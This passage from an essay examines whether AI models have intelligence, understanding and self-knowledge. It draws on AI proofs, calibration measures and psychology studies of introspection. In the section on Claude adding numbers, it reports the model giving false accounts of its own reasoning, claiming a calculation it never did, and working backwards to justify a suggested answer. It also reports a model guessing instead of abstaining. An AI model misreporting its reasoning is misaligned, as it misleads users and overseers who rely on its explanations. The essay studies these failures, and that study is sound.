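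A more interesting alternative is search. In mathematics, a program can reject false proofs, so a system can succeed even if nearly all its attempts fail. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of being right, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. People would hear only about the successes. Tao judged it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the Jacobian counterexample, so the model must at least have narrowed the search a great deal. Choosing promising attempts from a vast number of possibilities is much of what Newell and Simon meant by intelligence.

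People also chose the problems and guided some of the work, so the models don't deserve all the credit. Even so, these results are strong evidence of intelligence in the sense of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They also make it hard to argue that models have only crystallized abilities, since no stored procedure had been enough to solve these problems before.

Mathematical results produced by AI are weaker evidence of understanding. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen point out in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation of its counterexample. They could explain which combinations of variables appear in it, but not their coefficients. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, describes an even more extreme case, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers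 passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". By this account, mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but not why.

For Beckmann and Queloz, principled understanding brings many facts under a few principles, and a 17-million-line proof doesn't appear to do that. But the proof's length doesn't show that the model lacked a guiding idea, because Lean requires every small step and there may be no short proof. Researchers could look for the idea in the model's activations, as they did with the rotations. They could also ask the model to adapt the proof to a related problem, which would be easier for a system that understood why the proof worked than for one that had found it by trial and error.

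### The dispute over human-level intelligence

Some researchers thought the question of intelligence was settled even before these results. In a February 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a computer scientist, a linguist and two philosophers answer yes and call the evidence clear (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Their examples, quoted in Briefly's piece of the same title, include a Turing test in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad, help with proving theorems, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

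Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. This conclusion rests on the argument that people apply stricter standards to machines than to each other, since nobody expects a person to be good at everything before calling them intelligent. The mathematics that AI systems produced in the following months strengthened the case, because it went beyond what any human mathematician had done.

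Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that they confuse success at individual tasks with intelligence as a whole, and that they reach their conclusion by changing what "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has historically meant. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A system that is good at many different things has general intelligence in one ordinary sense, but it may not be AGI, which many people take to mean a system that can do almost any mental work a person can.

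Much of this dispute is therefore about words, but part of it is about evidence. Marcus' complaint about individual tasks was stronger when models were good mainly at well-known tests. It is weaker against new proofs in several fields of mathematics, though the proofs are limited to mathematics, where a computer or an expert can check the answer.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. The gap fits how developers train models, because rewarding a correct proof is much easier than rewarding good judgement about a business plan or a friendship. The gap also explains how a model can prove a famous theorem and still make mistakes that a careful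 assistant would not. An average over such uneven abilities isn't very informative for a user, whether or not it reaches the human level.

### More than one kind of understanding

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested in 2023 that whether a language model understands may not be a yes-or-no question. People have small memories and learn from little experience, so they rely on concepts and simple models of cause and effect that carry over to new situations. A language model can draw on statistical relationships among billions of words. Mitchell and Krakauer proposed that this might be a different kind of understanding, suited to different problems, and that researchers should study what each kind can do.

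The experiments give the proposal some support. The network trained on modular addition learned a compact rule, but it needed thousands of passes through its examples, while a child who can read a clock might get the idea from a few examples. Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 is reliable for small numbers but differs from the method taught in schools. The models in the Potemkin study gave correct definitions but also made mistakes that would seem odd in a person.

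The proposal would make the word "understanding" useless if every successful method counted as a kind of it. Beckmann and Queloz's tests help to prevent this, because a memorised answer connects nothing and so fails them all. The kinds of understanding are also useful for different tasks. A proof checker will accept a correct proof of any length, but a doctor whose patient doesn't fit the textbook needs to know which new fact would change the diagnosis. A short list of causes is more useful for that than 17 million correct steps.

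## Is knowing when you are wrong a sign of understanding?

A doctor who understands a disease should notice when a patient doesn't fit the textbook, and become less sure of the diagnosis. This suggests that confidence judgements could reveal whether a person or a model understands a subject, although good confidence judgements and understanding can each occur without the other.

### Forecasting rain from a table

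Suppose a clerk at a weather station has to forecast rain but knows nothing about weather. A previous employee left a list of how often rain followed each movement of the barometer. Each morning the clerk checks how the needle moved overnight and announces the matching percentage. Over 100 typical days, the results might look like this.

| Needle overnight | Days | Forecast of rain | Days with rain |
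|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | 30 | 70% | 21 |
| Held steady | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| Rose | 30 | 10% | 3 |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated and separate rainy days from dry ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77. In an example from Steyvers and Peters, GPT-3.5's confidence separated its right and wrong answers about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.778. A system can therefore be well calibrated and discriminate reasonably well without understanding anything.

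The clerk's ignorance would show after a move to a mountain station, where slopes and local winds also affect the rain. The clerk would keep announcing 70%, while a meteorologist would distrust the old list before seeing a bad forecast. A second list could record how reliable the first is at other stations, but it wouldn't help at a station missing from both. The models that Yax and colleagues trained to predict their own accuracy had a similar weakness, since on unfamiliar topics their predictions mostly tracked how consistent their answers were.

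### Skill without self-knowledge

People who know a subject well can also misjudge how well they know it. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, writes that most people overestimate their understanding of how things work, and that scientists may not be so different. Discover's *The Brain Has a Blind Spot for 'Unknown Unknowns'* gives the example of Boston's Big Dig, a road project that finished far over budget and years late although experts had planned it. One project is weak evidence, because planners can have reasons to promise a low price. Steyvers and Peters likewise write that apparent overconfidence in experiments can be the best strategy, depending on what people gain or lose by it.

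The same caution applies to chatbots. Claude Fable 5.2 leads AA-Omniscience in accuracy, yet when it doesn't answer correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. It may have learned to guess because training rewarded guessing, even when it had some internal signal that the answer was doubtful. Knowing obscure facts is also different from understanding them.

A fairer comparison of skill and self-knowledge has to allow for how well someone does the task itself. AUROC doesn't fully do this. Liu and colleagues describe a measure from psychology that does, the M-ratio:

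M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

d′ ("d-prime") measures how well someone tells right options from wrong ones in the task. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the observed difference in confidence between right and wrong answers if confidence used all the evidence behind the choices. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. Suppose one student has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.2, and another has a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.9. Their M-ratios are 0.6 and 0.9, so the first student knows more, but the second makes better use of what they know when judging themselves. A ratio above 1 means confidence draws on information that didn't affect the choice.

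In the studies that Liu and colleagues review, the M-ratio was about 0.62 to 0.92 for models' stated confidence and 0.85 to 1.05 for token probabilities, although the two ranges come from different models. Models with similar accuracy had clearly different ratios. In a study of digit puzzles, the most accurate reasoning models were not always the best at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Training smaller models on the written reasoning of larger ones made the smaller models worse at telling the two apart. Ability at a task and the ability to judge one's own answers are partly separate in models, as they are in people.

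### Do people know why they choose?

Self-knowledge also includes knowing how you reached an answer, and people are often wrong about this. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it.

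Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and people had to tie the ends together. Most couldn't find one of the solutions, attaching a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Maier then casually set a cord in motion, and people typically thought of the pendulum within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned this hint. Some people had first watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had established was no help. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

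Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behaviour by looking for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. In another of their experiments, 152 students read an emotional scene from the novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene. But 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the scene's impact, and those who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect. The students who had read the description judged its influence no better than they would have by guessing.

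Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments don't show how often people misreport their reasons in general. They add that, despite their expertise, their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Other psychologists, including Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon in 1984, defended verbal reports as valuable evidence about thinking.

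Failures of this kind are weak evidence about understanding. People who solved Maier's problem understood well enough how a pendulum would help, even if they were wrong about where the idea came from.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separately computed last digit.

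The estimate comes from activation patterns that respond to the approximate sizes of the two numbers. The last digit comes from a pattern for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Like an entry in a memorised addition table, this pattern activates others for answers ending in 5.

The researchers confirmed that the last-digit pattern affects the output by testing it in a different setting. The same pattern was active when Claude predicted the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is the volume number plus 1959, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the pattern with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998.

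When someone asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. According to Anthropic, Claude learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing sums "in its head".

Claude's account is what an outsider would have guessed, like the students' predictions about the crib. It correctly explains why the sum is 95, but it misdescribes what the model did to get there. The example is therefore evidence that Claude lacks some knowledge of itself, but not evidence that it fails to understand addition.

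A model's false report of how it reached an answer does more harm when the answer itself has no support. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate. Claude said it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When the question included a suggested answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. A reader who only checked whether the method looked sensible would have trusted the answer too much.

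Newer models may describe their own decisions better than older ones. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 could report how much weight it gave to different factors about as well as people could, but GPT-4o could not.

### How does a zipper work?

People also overestimate how well they can explain everyday things. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil taught participants to rate their understanding on a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

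1. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers.
2. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked.
3. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
4. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. Many participants expressed "genuine surprise and new humility", a phrase quoted in Discover. Later researchers reported the illusion in experts as well as novices.

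One explanation is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, someone rating their understanding of a zipper may be thinking about how to close one.

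*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three experiments in which trying to explain one thing lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of other things. For example, people who had tried to explain a zipper reported knowing less about how snow forms. This casts doubt on researchers' long-held assumption that writing an explanation reveals the particular gaps in what a person knows. Part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence, which would make people less overconfident on average but wouldn't help them tell which things they understand.

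### Why self-knowledge might still be part of understanding

Despite these failures, there is a good argument that understanding a subject includes some ability to judge one's own grasp of it. Someone who knows why a rule works also knows what it depends on, and so has some idea of where it stops working. For example, someone who knows the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180° knows that it assumes a flat surface, and would be wary of applying the rule to a globe. Someone who has only memorised the rule has no reason to be less sure of it there. Yet a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator can have three right angles, which add up to 270°.

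Understanding should also help people notice their errors, because a wrong answer often conflicts with something else they know. Gemma 3 27B can do this to some extent, although it accepted 68% of its own wrong answers to trivia questions. Kumaran and colleagues measured how well it told right answers from wrong ones, again using d′. It scored 1.67 on its own answers. When the wrong answers came from elsewhere, it scored 2.57 if they were plausible and 5.08 if they were unrelated to the question. Its own errors were probably harder to spot because each was the answer it had given the highest probability. When Gemma rejected one of its errors, it changed the answer 97% of the time, compared with 27% when it accepted the error.

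Steyvers and Peters suggested in 2025 that language models may not separately evaluate their own answers unless prompted to. Later work found that Gemma stores such an evaluation immediately after its answer, which is evidence against their suggestion, at least for that model.

A system can monitor itself without understanding much. Steyvers and Peters describe experiments in which rats waited longer for a food reward when they were more confident in a decision. Their waiting times matched the pattern of confidence reports from humans and monkeys. The rats had useful information about their own decisions, but presumably little understanding of the task.

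Expecting a model to recognise every kind of error may also be stricter than the standard for people. Steyvers and Peters cite a theory that human confidence comes from how consistent a person's candidate answers are. If the theory is right, people will also tend to miss errors they would make every time. A student who has always believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia will feel sure of it, but may still understand a lot about the country.

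### What would count as evidence?

Liu and colleagues conclude that language models "are not yet capable of robust metacognition". They also describe a continuing debate over whether models monitor themselves at all or only reproduce how people talk about doing so. Five kinds of test could help settle the debate.

| Test | Evidence for self-knowledge | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar subjects | Confidence is lower for wrong answers, including ones the model repeats | Confidence depends only on how consistent the answers are |
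| Finding its own errors | The model rejects wrong answers that it had considered probable | It rejects only answers that it had considered improbable |
| Comparison with an outsider | The model predicts its own behaviour better than another system with the same information | The other system predicts it equally well |
| Changed conditions | Confidence falls when a rule no longer applies | Confidence follows the wording or irrelevant details |
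| Effect on behaviour | Doubt leads the model to check, ask or abstain | The model expresses doubt and carries on as before |

Results from the first test are mostly negative so far, although they come from small models. Gemma's results on the second test are partly positive, because token probability did not predict which of its own errors Gemma would reject.

The comparison with an outsider matters because a model could describe itself accurately using only general knowledge about language models. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that models predict their own behaviour better than they predict another model's, which some researchers take as a sign that models have privileged access to their own states. Liu and colleagues cite experiments based on neurofeedback, in which people see a score calculated from their brain activity and try to change the score. Researchers gave models example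 texts with scores calculated from the models' own activations, then asked them to report or change the scores. Models with up to 70 billion parameters often did better than chance, but only for a small part of their activations. Another study, which tested models' knowledge of language, found no ability to introspect.

Evidence on models' behaviour is also mixed. Steering Gemma's confidence changed how often it declined to answer, but Liu and colleagues report that models often fail to act on information that predicts their success.

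Failing a test of whether it knows when it is wrong is only weak evidence that a model doesn't understand a subject, since experts can be overconfident about things they understand. Passing would be stronger evidence, especially if the model became less sure for the right reason. For example, researchers could ask a model about triangles on flat and curved surfaces, and check whether it becomes less confident that the angles add up to 180° when the triangle is on a globe, before anyone corrects it. They could then alter the model's internal representation of the surface. If its answer and its confidence both changed to match the new surface, its doubt would come from what it knows about geometry.
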